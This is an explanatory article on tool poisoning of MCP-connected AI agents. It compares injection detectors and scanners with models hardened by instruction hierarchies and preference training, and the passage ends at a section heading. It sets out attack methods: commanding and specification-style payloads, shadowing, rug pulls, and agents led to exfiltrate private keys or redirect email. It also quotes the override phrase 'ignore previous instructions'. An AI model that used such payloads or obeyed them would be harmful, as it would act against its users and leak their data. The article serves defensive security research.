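# Separate injection detectors or a hardened agent model: two defences against poisoned tool descriptions

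## Poisoned tool descriptions and the two defences

Tool poisoning is an attack on AI agents, here meaning language models that can operate other software. Given a user's request, an agent picks a tool, such as a program that reads files or sends email, fills in the inputs and works from the result. It chooses tools mainly by their short descriptions, which are often written by people the user has never heard of. An attacker who controls a description can insert text that makes the agent act against the user's intent. In *MCPTox*, a benchmark built on tools from 45 live servers, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that this attack succeeded in 72.8% of attempts on the most susceptible agent they tested.

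Developers can defend against poisoned tool descriptions in two ways. They can use a detector, a separate model trained to label text as injected or benign, to check each description before the agent sees it. Many detectors run inside a scanner, a program that may also apply fixed rules or use a general language model to judge the text. Alternatively, the developer of the agent's own model can train it to disregard commands from sources without authority to give them, which produces a hardened model. Both are difficult because a tool description is meant to influence the agent, so the defence must remove only the wrong influence.

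### From a server's list to the model's context

Most of the research concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard through which outside servers offer tools to an agent. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024. In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) divide the system into a host, a client and a server. The host is the application the user works in, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. The client runs inside the host and maintains the connection to the server, an outside program that exposes the tools. Huang, Huang and colleagues count more than 18,000 servers on a single directory, MCP Market. The MCP project reports close to half a billion downloads a month for its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

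A client receives tool descriptions when it asks a server for its list of tools. In the worked example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the current specification, the server returns a tool named `get_weather` with a one-line description and a schema for its inputs. The schema lists one parameter, the location, documented as "City name or zip code". The name, description and parameter documentation together make up the tool metadata, and an attacker can write in any of them. The reply also sets a cache time of 300,000 milliseconds, so the client can reuse the list for five minutes before asking again.

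The host then copies the metadata into the model's input. *Subverting Tool Arguments* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) places this step before the user's request. The host gathers the definitions from all its servers and writes them into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the model's input. Anthropic's *Define tools* describes the same arrangement for Anthropic's models, with the API building a special system prompt from the tool definitions and any system prompt the developer supplied. OpenAI's *Function calling*, however, describes how developers can hold back rarely used tools until the model needs them, so some descriptions arrive in the middle of a task.

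The model first uses the user's request at this step, when it compares the request with the descriptions, chooses a tool and writes the inputs. The client then sends the call to the server, and the result goes back into the same context.

So a sentence by an unknown server author ends up beside the developer's own instructions. Dai and colleagues point out that nothing in the architecture keeps them apart, because the model processes the whole context as one sequence of tokens, and every part of it can affect the output. In a March 2026 post, the standard's maintainers concede the general problem that language models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from those an attacker has embedded in a web page or an email (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

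Few agent frameworks or client applications check a tool's description before it reaches the model. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, read the code of eleven frameworks, the libraries with which programmers build agents, and found that every one passes the description into the model's context unchanged. Huang and colleagues tested seven client applications and found that five did no static validation of the metadata. The standard requires clients to treat a tool's annotations, an optional field about its behaviour, as untrusted unless the server is trusted. That rule limits what the client program may rely on but does not restrict the description text, which, as Shaikh and Montaruli note, the protocol does not limit in length or content.

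### One tool, three descriptions

An honest description of a file-reading tool might be "Opens the text file at a path the user chooses and returns its contents." When a user asks for a summary of a project report, the agent calls the tool with the report's path.

Suppose a prankster wants the agent to open the tool's own welcome note instead. He can add an order to the description that the agent must open the note first, whatever the user has asked for. Poisoned text that contains an order is a commanding payload. Or he can falsify the documentation by stating that the path is normally the location of the welcome note. This is a specification-style payload, which presents what the attacker wants as the tool's ordinary documented behaviour.

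The user sees the same wrong file in both cases, but the two attacks differ in what a defender can flag or refuse. The command has nothing to do with reading a project report, and deleting it would leave a working description. Dai and colleagues argue that a false specification contains no order to flag or refuse, and that the wrong input looks justified by what the tool is supposed to do. An agent that follows the specification makes only the call that the user's task seems to require, but with one wrong value.

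Real payloads are better seen as a range from open commands to false documentation, because some mix the two. Some early examples gave an order and supported it with an invented technical reason, and the specification-style descriptions that Dai and colleagues generated may also contain gently worded suggestions. The early definitions sit at the command end of this range. Wang and colleagues define tool poisoning as malicious *instructions* in a tool's metadata, which, read strictly, excludes a false statement about a parameter.

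Legitimate tool descriptions also contain many instructions. Anthropic asks developers to describe what a tool does, when the model should use it and how it behaves, and it is natural to write the "when" as an instruction, such as "use this tool first" or "use that one for large files". The MCP specification advises developers whose tools keep a record such as a shopping basket to include its expiry time in the description so that the model can take it into account. Dai and colleagues give the clearest example, a database tool whose description begins with an instruction to execute a statement. They suggest that such wording is one reason why DataSentinel, a general-purpose prompt injection detector, flagged at least 85% of the benign descriptions they tested. Shaikh and Montaruli ran a simple rule-based scanner on 125 benign descriptions and got nine false alarms, six of them for descriptions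 that only directed the model to a sibling tool better suited to the job.

Grammar alone does not distinguish legitimate instructions in a tool description from illegitimate ones. An instruction is illegitimate if it serves neither the tool's function nor the user's request. A detector that reads the description at installation cannot compare it with the user's request, because the user has not made one yet.

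### The 2025 disclosure and the rug pull

Invariant Labs, a company that builds security software for agents, named the attack on 1 April 2025. In its *MCP Security Notification* (2025), Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer describe two experiments on Cursor. In one, they gave the agent a tool that adds two numbers and whose description contained injected commands. The agent read the user's private keys and a configuration file and passed their contents to the server as an extra input. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its simplified dialog hid the stolen text.

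Their other experiment used two servers at once. A trusted server supplied a tool for sending email, and a malicious one supplied the adding tool again, this time with a description that gave a supposed technical reason to redirect all mail. The agent sent every message to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient, and it never had to call the malicious tool. Security writers call this shadowing. It means that one poisoned description endangers every tool in the session.

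The firm that published these demonstrations gave no success rates, and it recommended its own product among the remedies. Later work still supported the demonstrations. Wang and colleagues built 1,348 test cases on 353 real tools, and OWASP, a foundation that publishes lists of software security risks, included tool poisoning in its list for MCP.

The same notification describes the rug pull, in which a server changes a tool's description after the user has approved it. The protocol allows such changes because honest servers also add and revise tools. A server can announce that its tool list has changed, and the client then fetches the new one, but an attacker can skip the announcement. When Shaikh and Montaruli reported the problem, the maintainers of MCP's software kit rejected the report, arguing that the attacker controls the announcement, so protection has to come from the host's review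 of tool calls.

Invariant Labs recommends pinning instead. The client computes a hash of the approved description, a short fingerprint that changes if a single character does, and compares it with the hash of any description that arrives later. Shaikh and Montaruli propose the same check, paired with a scan of the content when the tool first registers. The hash can't show whether a change is harmful or whether the description was poisoned from the start, so a detector is needed to check the text. Because the detector's result applies only to the version it scanned, the client scans once at registration and again only when the hash changes. A hardened model doesn't need to track changes, since it processes the current description every time it runs.

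### Where each defence sits, and who can put it there

A separate detector checks the server's tool description before it reaches the agent. If it flags the text, the client can drop the tool or warn the user, and the agent never processes the payload. If it misses the payload, the full text enters the agent's context and the detector offers no further protection. A hardened model already has the poisoned description in its context, so it has to ignore the payload while still using the legitimate part of the description to call the tool correctly. A developer can use both defences, so that an attack has to get past the detector and then the model.

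The user's approval comes even later, at the moment of the call, and is a weak safeguard. Huang and colleagues found that Claude Desktop and the coding assistant Cline show every input before a call, but users must scroll sideways through the dialog to see them all, and people who approve calls all day stop looking.

Almost anyone along the path can run a detector, because it needs no access to the agent's model. The maker of a client can scan each tool list as it arrives. The operator of a registry, a public directory of servers, can scan submissions before listing them, though a one-time check will miss a later rug pull. Companies can also buy scanners. Dai and colleagues tested products from Cisco and Snyk alongside freely available detectors.

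Only people who can change a model's weights can harden it. For a closed commercial model, that means its developer. Others can harden open-weight models, and Dai and colleagues fine-tuned a hardened model of their own as well as testing Meta-SecAlign, a published pair of hardened models. Everyone else can only choose between models, and Shaikh and Montaruli advise organisations to treat that choice as a security decision.

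The organisations that could act on this may not do so. Shaikh and Montaruli filed five reports with four organisations, which rejected all five. LangChain replied that its library should pass the information along unchanged. Microsoft replied that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted. Deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, expects users to vet outside servers themselves.

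The two teams also disagree about which layer provides the protection today. Shaikh and Montaruli attribute all the resistance they saw to the models, apart from some accidental side effects of framework design. Huang and colleagues tested seven clients with nearly the same model and conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. Both could be right about what they tested, because a programming framework does little more than pass text to a model, while a finished application adds dialogs, warnings and sometimes its own check.

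### What the studies measure

Research on hardened models usually reports an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Research on detectors reports a detection rate, the share of poisoned descriptions that the detector or scanner flags. Some of the attacks that a detector misses would have failed anyway, so a detector that catches 60% of attacks can leave an attack success rate below 40%.

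The stealthy attack success rate combines detection and attack success. It is the share of attempts that both pass the detectors and succeed against the agent. If *a* is the attack success rate with no defence and *d* is the detection rate on the same attempts, the stealthy rate must lie between max(0, *a* − *d*) and min(*a*, 1 − *d*). It is lowest when the detector flags as many as possible of the attacks that would have succeeded, and highest when it flags as many as possible of those that would have failed.

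Dai and colleagues publish all three figures for the same attacks. The table shows four of the attack methods they tested, run on MCPTox test cases against the model Qwen3.8-27B, with five detectors and scanners screening the text. An attack counts as detected if any of the five flags it. Combined is a fixed template that orders the model to ignore its earlier instructions. PISmith-Nano is a model trained to write injections, AttackMove refines an added instruction through repeated trials, and GRAFT, the team's own method, produces payloads written like specifications. The range in the fourth column is calculated from the two columns before it.

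| Attack | Attack success rate, no defence | Detection rate | Range these two allow | Stealthy attack success rate, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 72.6% | 100.0% | 0% | 0.0% |
| PISmith-Nano | 60.0% | 61.3% | 0–38.7% | 28.0% |
| AttackMove | 81.3% | 49.3% | 32.0–50.7% | 36.0% |
| GRAFT | 88.0% | 18.7% | 69.3–81.3% | 72.0% |

In the PISmith-Nano row, the detectors catch 61% of attacks. They would leave the user as exposed as a hypothetical hardened model on which the same attack succeeds 28% of the time. The hardened model would seem clearly better if the two percentages were compared directly, because the detectors appear to let 39% of attacks through.

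By the same arithmetic, about 92% of the AttackMove attempts that the detectors flagged would have succeeded, against 71% of those they missed. For PISmith-Nano the figures were 52% and 72%, so although the detectors flagged a larger share of its attempts, nearly half of the flagged ones would have failed anyway. Chance may account for some of these differences, since the whole study has only 109 tasks across three datasets. Even so, the remaining danger can't be worked out from a detection rate alone. A fair comparison of the two defences needs the same attacks, underlying model and user requests, and should compare the detector's stealthy rate with the hardened model's plain attack success rate.

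Even attack success rates measure different things in different studies. Dai and colleagues require the agent to call the targeted tool with every value the attacker chose. Shaikh and Montaruli count a case once the agent has sent a call aimed at the attacker, or once their own monitoring server has received a request. They confirmed the theft of a planted secret in only 12.1% of the cases they class as vulnerable.

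Each defence also has a drawback, and the two drawbacks are measured differently. For a detector, the measure is the false-positive rate, the share of benign descriptions that it flags. Even a low rate can make most alerts false, because poisoned descriptions are presumably rare. Suppose a client meets 1,000 descriptions, ten of them poisoned, and its detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%. It will flag nine poisoned tools and about twenty benign ones, so about two-thirds of its alerts will be false. Combining detectors can raise the false-positive rate further. Of the five detectors used for the table, four each flagged 1.3% of the benign MCPTox descriptions and the other flagged none, so the combined rate is between 1.3% and 5.2%, depending on how many of their false positives overlap.

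The drawback of a hardened model is lower tool-use utility, meaning that the agent picks and calls the right tool less often when nothing is poisoned. A model that never called a tool would resist all tool poisoning, but it would have no tool-use utility. When a separate detector raises a false positive, the user loses one tool or is interrupted once, and someone can review and correct the mistake. Lost utility is harder to notice because it is spread across all the agent's work, and a user may never learn that a better call was available.

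All these numbers depend on who is attacking. Most test sets contain attacks written without a particular defence in mind. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned with knowledge of the defence it faces, and a defence that does well on a fixed test set can do much worse against it. Transfer refers to whether an attack that beats one defence also beats another, and whether training against one attack protects a model against others. It determines how much a detector adds when run in front of a hardened model, since an attack that beats both with the same wording leaves the pair little better than either alone.

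## How detectors and scanners examine a tool description

Most trained detectors are text classifiers, like email spam filters. A classifier gives each tool description a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the text contains an attack. The client or scanner compares the score with a threshold, then blocks the tool, warns the user or lets the description through. *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks* (Mattsson, Nyberg and colleagues, 2026) describes several such classifiers for tool descriptions, including one based on BERT, a small language model that Google introduced in 2018.

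### From labelled text to a score

Training a detector requires descriptions already labelled as poisoned or benign. Mattsson and colleagues took 485 poisoned descriptions from MCPTox. They collected benign ones with a crawler they wrote to extract tool descriptions from public code repositories, including those of Amazon, Microsoft and Atlassian, and checked by hand that these contained no attacks. The combined set had 1,440 descriptions, about a third of them poisoned. They set a tenth aside for testing. They paraphrased the rest by machine-translating each description into Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean and back into English, then added the paraphrases that differed enough from the original. This increased the training set from roughly 1,000 examples to nearly 4,000.

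A tokeniser cuts each description into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a number from a fixed vocabulary. An encoder then converts these numbers into vectors, lists of values that represent each token in its context. The encoder BERT uses the words on both sides of a token, so "ignore" in "ignore upper and lower case" gets a different vector from "ignore" in "ignore the user". Many injection detectors use DeBERTa, Microsoft's later refinement of BERT. Both are small next to an agent's model, with tens or hundreds of millions of parameters instead of billions. BERT can process only 512 tokens at once, so a scanner that uses it must split a long description and check the pieces separately.

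A final layer turns the encoder's output into the score. At first the scores are close to useless, and training adjusts the model's weights to reduce a measure of error called the cross-entropy loss. Xing, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *MCP-Guard*, use the standard form to train a detector for MCP. Each training example has an error that depends on its true label and on the detector's score, *ŷ*:

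$$\text{error} = \begin{cases} -\ln \hat{y} & \text{for an attack} \\ -\ln(1-\hat{y}) & \text{for a benign text} \end{cases}$$

The loss is the average of these errors over all examples. A poisoned description with a score of 0.9 has an error of 0.105, while one with a score of 0.1 has an error of 2.303, about 22 times as much. Confident mistakes therefore influence training the most.

### Choosing the threshold

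Suppose a detector has scored 100 poisoned and 1,000 benign descriptions. The table uses invented figures to show what happens as the operator raises the detector's threshold.

| Flag if the score exceeds | Poisoned descriptions missed | Benign descriptions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 of 100 | 80 of 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 100 | 20 of 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 35 of 100 | 2 of 1,000 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 avoids 18 false alarms but lets 25 more attacks through. The detector and its scores are the same in every row. A registry with staff to review each alert might choose 0.2, while a client that interrupts its users at every alert might need 0.9.

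A detector's score can overstate the chance that a given tool is poisoned, because poisoned descriptions may be rarer in use than in the training data. Mattsson and colleagues trained on about one poisoned description for every two benign ones. Suppose a detector's scores are accurate for that mixture, and it scores a description at 0.9, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only one description in a hundred is poisoned in use, the prior odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 2. The odds that this description is poisoned then fall by a factor of 49.5, which makes the probability about 15%.

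A safer way to set a threshold is to choose a tolerable false-positive rate and find the score that produces it on a sample of benign text. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) does this for Prompt Guard, Meta's family of injection detectors. At a threshold that flagged 1% of benign prompts, the original version caught 21.2% of the English attacks in Meta's private test, and the larger second-generation model caught 97.5%. Yet their AUCs were almost the same, at 0.987 and 0.98. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign text, so it averages over all thresholds, including many that no one would use.

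### What the general detectors learned from

General injection detectors are meant to check any text that enters a language model. Protect AI, a security company, released a popular one in 2024, a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers train such detectors on legitimate text paired with injection attempts. In its example, the legitimate text is a request to summarise the day's agenda, and the injection is an order to ignore previous instructions and email the user's credentials to a stranger. A detector can tell the two texts in such a pair apart largely by their wording.

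Meta's first Prompt Guard had a broader target, covering both jailbreaks, which openly try to override a model's rules, and instructions hidden in third-party data (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). *PromptShield* (2025) reports that Prompt Guard labelled harmless inputs such as "hello!" as injections. After contacting Prompt Guard's developers, the PromptShield team used only its jailbreak score. Chennabasappa and colleagues later explained that the broader approach caused too many false positives because the detector had no information about the user's intent or the application's purpose.

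Meta therefore restricted Prompt Guard 2 to explicit jailbreak techniques: phrases that cancel earlier instructions, orders to adopt a forbidden role, and text that imitates the special markers in a model's input. There is a multilingual version with 86 million parameters and a version with 22 million that is weaker outside English. The training data includes benign web content, user prompts and ordinary instructions to language models, as well as collected injections and jailbreaks, synthetic attacks and the results of attacking earlier versions. In addition to using the cross-entropy loss, training penalises overconfident predictions on benign prompts, which is meant to reduce false positives on unfamiliar text. Meta also changed the tokeniser so that attackers can't easily disguise a phrase by altering its spacing.

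That list of training text does not include tool documentation. The narrower scope also leaves out much of tool poisoning. The prankster's order to open the welcome note "whatever the user has asked for" is a borderline case, since it overrides the user without using a typical jailbreak phrase. His false statement about the file path is clearly outside the scope.

### Detectors trained on tool descriptions

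Training on tool descriptions should help with both problems, because the training data includes honest documentation that contains instructions as well as attacks in the same format. Xing and colleagues start from E5, a multilingual model that places texts with similar meanings close together, and retrain all its weights because MCP text differs so much from E5's original training data. They use 3,105 benign tool descriptions and 2,153 attacks, with four-fifths for training and the rest for testing.

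Xing and colleagues use attacks that resemble tool poisoning more in format than in content. They insert samples from a collection of 70,448 into the fields of MCP tool records, but 97% of the collection consists of jailbreak instructions, produced by combining 38 templates with requests that GPT-4 wrote. Other samples are database and shell commands that target the software behind a tool, not the agent's choice of action. None of the collection's ten categories plainly corresponds to a specification-style payload.

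Mattsson and colleagues used real tool poisoning attacks, but these all come from one benchmark, while the benign text comes from working software. A detector could therefore succeed by telling the benchmark's authors from the software's. The researchers calculated how much each token contributed to their BERT model's decisions. "Must", "should" and "will" pushed the score towards malicious, while "about", "get", "details" and "list" pushed it towards benign. "Delete" and "execute", which a person might pick as warning signs, were not among the most influential words.

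So the model had learned in part to recognise instructions, which honest descriptions also contain. The team also trained a support vector classifier, a much simpler method based on weighted word counts. Like BERT, it separated poisoned from benign test descriptions perfectly, which suggests that vocabulary was enough to distinguish them. Mattsson and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have been easy and that their detectors would perform poorly on attacks unlike those in MCPTox. Both models would have difficulty detecting a payload that avoids "must" and describes a parameter in the dry style of an ordinary specification.

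### Rules for words, characters and length

Scanners usually combine a trained detector with checks that need less computation, or leave the detector out. The simplest check looks for known phrases. Cisco's MCP scanner can run offline with ten sets of rules in YARA, a pattern language that malware analysts use. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) lists the sets, which cover tool poisoning, coercive wording, credential theft and several kinds of code injection. Cisco's scanner applies them to the description and the input schema. The scanner in *Exposed by Design* (2026), a survey of MCP servers on the open internet, matches descriptions against 47 injection templates such as "ignore previous instructions".

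An operator can see which rule raised an alert and add a new one the same day. But a paraphrase gets past the rules, and Cisco's unmodified rules missed most of the poisoned descriptions in Mattsson and colleagues' test set. Broader rules can also flag legitimate descriptions. Some of MCP-Guard's patterns match shell program names and sensitive file paths, which a legitimate description of a command-line tool may well mention.

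Xing and colleagues had this problem when they combined their rules into the first stage of MCP-Guard. The initial keywords caught most attacks but flagged too many benign descriptions. Because a match at this stage rejects the text immediately, later stages can't correct a false positive, though they can still catch an attack that the rules missed. The team therefore narrowed the rules so that nearly all alerts would be correct, accepting that the rules would find only 39% of attacks.

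Other rules flag text that a human reviewer can't read. Shaikh and Montaruli distinguish between invisible characters, which reach the model unchanged, and visible text in an encoding such as Base64, which the model has to decode. A scanner can find invisible characters by checking each character against a list, although some have legitimate uses in emoji and in languages such as Arabic. In Shaikh and Montaruli's experiments, attacks in the Unicode-encoding class failed in all 209 tests, so this check may prevent few attacks on the models they used. It still helps ensure that a reviewer sees the same text as the model.

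Attacks that used plain-text Chinese or German instructions in tool descriptions and presented them as compliance requirements succeeded in 66.0% of tests, compared with 27.2% for tool-description attacks in general. English keyword rules don't catch these instructions, and Mattsson and colleagues trained and tested their detectors only on English.

Scanners may also flag unusually long descriptions. Length is weak evidence either way, because a complicated tool needs a lot of documentation and a false specification can fit in one sentence.

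To catch rug pulls, the scanner in *Exposed by Design* requests the tool list twice, either 30 seconds apart or with a tool call in between, and compares each tool's name and schema hash. If the hash does not cover the main description, a server could rewrite the description without triggering the check. Pinning a tool therefore requires hashing everything the model will read.

### Asking a language model to judge

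A scanner can also ask a general language model whether a description is safe. The model needs no special training and can consider the meaning of a sentence that no rule anticipates. In MCP-Guard this is the last of three stages, after the rules and the trained detector. The prompt tells the model to act as a security auditor and answer only "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure". An answer of "safe" or "unsafe" is final. If the model answers "unsure", the system uses the trained detector's score instead and flags the description if the score is above a threshold. Xing and colleagues suggest 0.45. With that threshold, a description that scored 0.6 would pass if the model answered "safe" but would be flagged if it answered "unsure".

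Xing and colleagues intended the judge to reduce false positives, but with all eight models they tried, it produced more of them than the first two stages alone. It also caught more attacks. They ran the judge at a temperature of 0.7, which adds some randomness, so two scans of the same description could give different results. This is a drawback for a client that scans once and relies on the result.

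Shi and colleagues' PromptArmor also tries to repair the text. It has an off-the-shelf model check the text for an injected prompt and copy out any it finds. Because the copy may differ from the original in spacing or punctuation, a program searches for the same words in the same order, allowing anything between them, and deletes the matching passage before the agent receives the text.

Shi and colleagues tested this procedure on the results that tools return, but it could also be applied to tool descriptions. It is suited to detecting commanding payloads. To detect a specification-style payload, the judge would have to determine that the documentation is wrong, and it usually has nothing to compare the documentation with.

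The wording of the prompt can trade missed attacks against false positives, much as a threshold does. When Shi and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the judge without explaining what prompt injection was, it missed 60% of the contaminated texts and almost never flagged a clean one. Adding a definition cut the misses to 16% but raised the false-positive rate to 11%. Newer models did well with either prompt. The smallest Qwen3 model flagged most clean texts when it answered directly and missed most attacks when it reasoned first, while the 32-billion-parameter version made few errors in either mode.

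Results from Shi and colleagues suggest that a language model is much harder to deceive as a judge than as an agent, even when it reads the same payload. Attacks succeeded on about 55% of the injected goals when GPT-4.1 was the undefended agent, but the same model missed almost none of the injections when its only job was to find them.

### Known-answer detection

DataSentinel, the detector that flagged so many benign descriptions in Dai and colleagues' tests, uses a language model in a different way. Instead of asking for an opinion, it gives the model a small task and checks whether the text disrupts it. In Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), *DataSentinel*, the defender generates a random secret key of seven characters and tells the detection model to repeat it while ignoring the text that follows. If the key comes back, the text counts as clean. If it doesn't, something in the text has presumably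 drawn the model away from its task, and the text counts as contaminated. Writing *g* for the detection model, *s* for the instruction, *x* for the text and *k* for the key, the rule is:

$$x \text{ is contaminated if } k \notin g(s \,\|\, x)$$

The double bar means that the text follows the instruction. The attacker may know the method but not the key.

An ordinary model makes an imperfect alarm because it sometimes resists an injection and repeats the key anyway. Liu and colleagues therefore train the detection model to be *more* vulnerable. They do this in rounds. An optimiser first searches for wording that makes an injected order work on a second model, which stands in for the application under protection, while the detection model still repeats the key. The team then updates the detection model to minimise:

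$$-\operatorname{mean}_{\text{contaminated}}\,\ell(k, g(s\,\|\,x)) \;+\; \beta \cdot \operatorname{mean}_{\text{clean}}\,\ell(k, g(s\,\|\,x))$$

The loss ℓ is small when the model repeats the key. The first term therefore trains the model not to repeat the key when the text is contaminated, and the second trains it to repeat the key when the text is clean. The constant β sets the balance between missed attacks and false positives. The trained detector outputs yes or no rather than a score, so its operator has no threshold to adjust later.

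Liu and colleagues tested DataSentinel on language tasks such as spam detection, grammar correction and summarisation. The clean data in these tasks seldom contains instructions, whereas tool descriptions often do. Because DataSentinel's detector is trained to be easily distracted by instructions, it may follow legitimate ones as readily as injected ones.

Specification-style payloads create the opposite problem. Liu and colleagues report that DataSentinel is less effective when the attacker wants the same kind of task done with a different result, because such an attack needs only misleading data and no competing instruction. A false statement about a file path similarly contains nothing to stop the detection model from repeating the key.

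### Information missing from the detector's input

A detector usually receives only a single tool description. It doesn't get the user's request, the other tools' descriptions or the call the agent will eventually make. It also has no access to the tool's code, so it can't check whether the description is true. For example, the statement that a path normally points to the welcome note may be true of a demonstration tool and false of a general file reader, but the detector would receive the same words in both cases.

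A client could easily supply some of this information, because it holds the full tool list. Its scanner could check whether a description refers to a tool on another server. Descriptions that directed the agent to a legitimate tool by name were among the most successful attacks in Shaikh and Montaruli's study. The check would not flag most honest references to sibling tools, but it would miss an attack that names no other tool.

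Waiting until the agent acts provides more context but creates other problems. Mattsson and colleagues designed their blocking program to run just before a tool call and classify the selected tool's description. By then the agent has already read every description in its context. In MCPTox, the poisoned tool influences the agent to carry out the harmful action with a legitimate tool, so a program that checks only the selected tool would examine the wrong description.

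Other systems monitor the agent's behaviour instead. MCIP-Guardian, which *MCP-DPT* (2026) describes in a survey of MCP defences, records who sends what information to whom and judges each call in the context of the whole interaction. Chennabasappa and colleagues pair Prompt Guard 2 with AlignmentCheck, which uses a large language model to check whether the agent's latest action serves the user's goal, given the agent's earlier steps. AlignmentCheck would probably catch an agent that reads private keys while adding numbers. It is less likely to catch an agent that calls the right tool with one wrong value, because the model has instructions to accept any action related to the user's objective and, when in doubt, to assume that nothing is wrong.

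## How an agent model is trained to discount embedded commands

When a hardened model chooses an action, its context contains the user's request, every tool description and the results of earlier calls. Developers usually rank these texts by source to determine which ones the model should follow as instructions.

### Ranking the sources of instructions

An instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of a model's input. As *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes it, every part of the input carries a label such as system, developer, user or tool response, and training teaches the model to follow the higher-ranked source when two conflict. The user's request should then override a conflicting order on a web page, however forceful the order's wording.

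OpenAI calls its ranking of instructions the Chain of Command. The October 2025 edition of its *Model Spec*, a public document on how the company's models should behave, has six levels. Root rules, which nobody can override, come first, followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, the application developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and guidelines that context alone can override. The lowest level has no authority and covers tool messages, the model's own earlier messages and any quoted or untrusted text. The model should ignore instructions in this material unless a higher-ranked instruction delegates authority to them, as when a user asks the agent to follow the steps in a file.

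A tool's results have no authority, but its description is handled differently. According to OpenAI, a system or developer message lists the available tools and explains what each does and how to call it. OpenAI also gives every instruction in the unquoted plain text of a developer message developer-level authority, one level above the user's. Read literally, this rule gives a stranger's tool description more authority than the user once the description is copied into a developer message.

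OpenAI presumably did not intend this, and some of its other rules could limit the damage. The model should disregard an instruction that conflicts with the intent behind a higher-ranked one, or that seems to be a mistake. The message format also has a content type for untrusted text, which a developer could use for third-party descriptions. But text of that type has no authority, and the agent has to follow some of a description to use the tool. The MCP specification does not resolve this conflict, because its rule about untrusted annotations applies only to client programs.

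A model should obey a tool description on some matters but not on others. It should accept the file-reading tool's documentation on which field takes the path, and refuse the prankster's order to open the welcome note first. Both sentences have the same author and the same label, so a ranking by source can't separate them. The model would have to limit the description's authority by subject, following it only on how to use its own tool. A payload that gives a command usually goes beyond that limit, but a false statement about where the path normally points stays within it, because it is about how to call the tool.

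### Preference training on one poisoned description

A ranking has no effect until the model learns to follow it in training. One common method trains the model on pairs of responses to the same input, making the better response more likely relative to the worse one. In the prankster's case, the input *x* contains the tool list, including the poisoned description, and the user's request for a summary of the project report. The preferred response *y<sub>w</sub>* is a call that opens the report, and the rejected response *y<sub>l</sub>* is the hijacked call, which opens the welcome note.

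Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns such a pair into a loss. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, use a loss that can be written as follows:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training, with weights θ, produces the whole response *y* to the input *x*. The reference π<sub>ref</sub> is a frozen copy of the model from before training, so the ratio ρ(*y*) measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of a response. The logistic function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>) converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how far the model can move from the reference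 while still noticeably reducing the loss. With a small β, such as the 0.1 that Chen and colleagues use, it can move a long way.

The formula comes from a problem with an explicit reward. Suppose *r*(*x*, *y*) scores each response, and training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The best possible model is then:

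$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

*Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard description of pairwise choices, sets the probability that a judge prefers *y<sub>w</sub>* to *y<sub>l</sub>* at σ(*r*(*x*, *y<sub>w</sub>*) − *r*(*x*, *y<sub>l</sub>*)). The term with *Z*(*x*) is the same for both responses, so it cancels. Replacing π* with π<sub>θ</sub> gives the expression inside the DPO loss, so the developer doesn't need a separate reward model.

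The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it can be low even if the clean call hasn't become more likely. The table shows this with invented probabilities and β = 0.1.

| | Clean call | Hijacked call | Any other response | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 70% | 10% | 0.693 |
| Possible result A | 60% | 7% | 33% | 0.537 |
| Possible result B | 10% | 0.35% | 89.65% | 0.489 |

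Result B has the lower loss, but the agent opens the right file half as often as it did before training. Most of the time it does something else, such as asking the user a question or making no call.

Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, work out when a single training step makes both responses less likely. Write *g<sub>w</sub>* and *g<sub>l</sub>* for the gradients of the two log-probabilities, the directions in which the weights would have to move to make each response more likely. To a first approximation, both probabilities fall when:

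$$\|g_w\|^2 < g_w \cdot g_l < \|g_l\|^2$$

The gradients for the preferred and rejected responses overlap so much that lowering the probability of the rejected response also lowers that of the preferred one. This could plausibly happen with two calls to the same tool that differ only in a file path.

### Meta-SecAlign and its separate role for data

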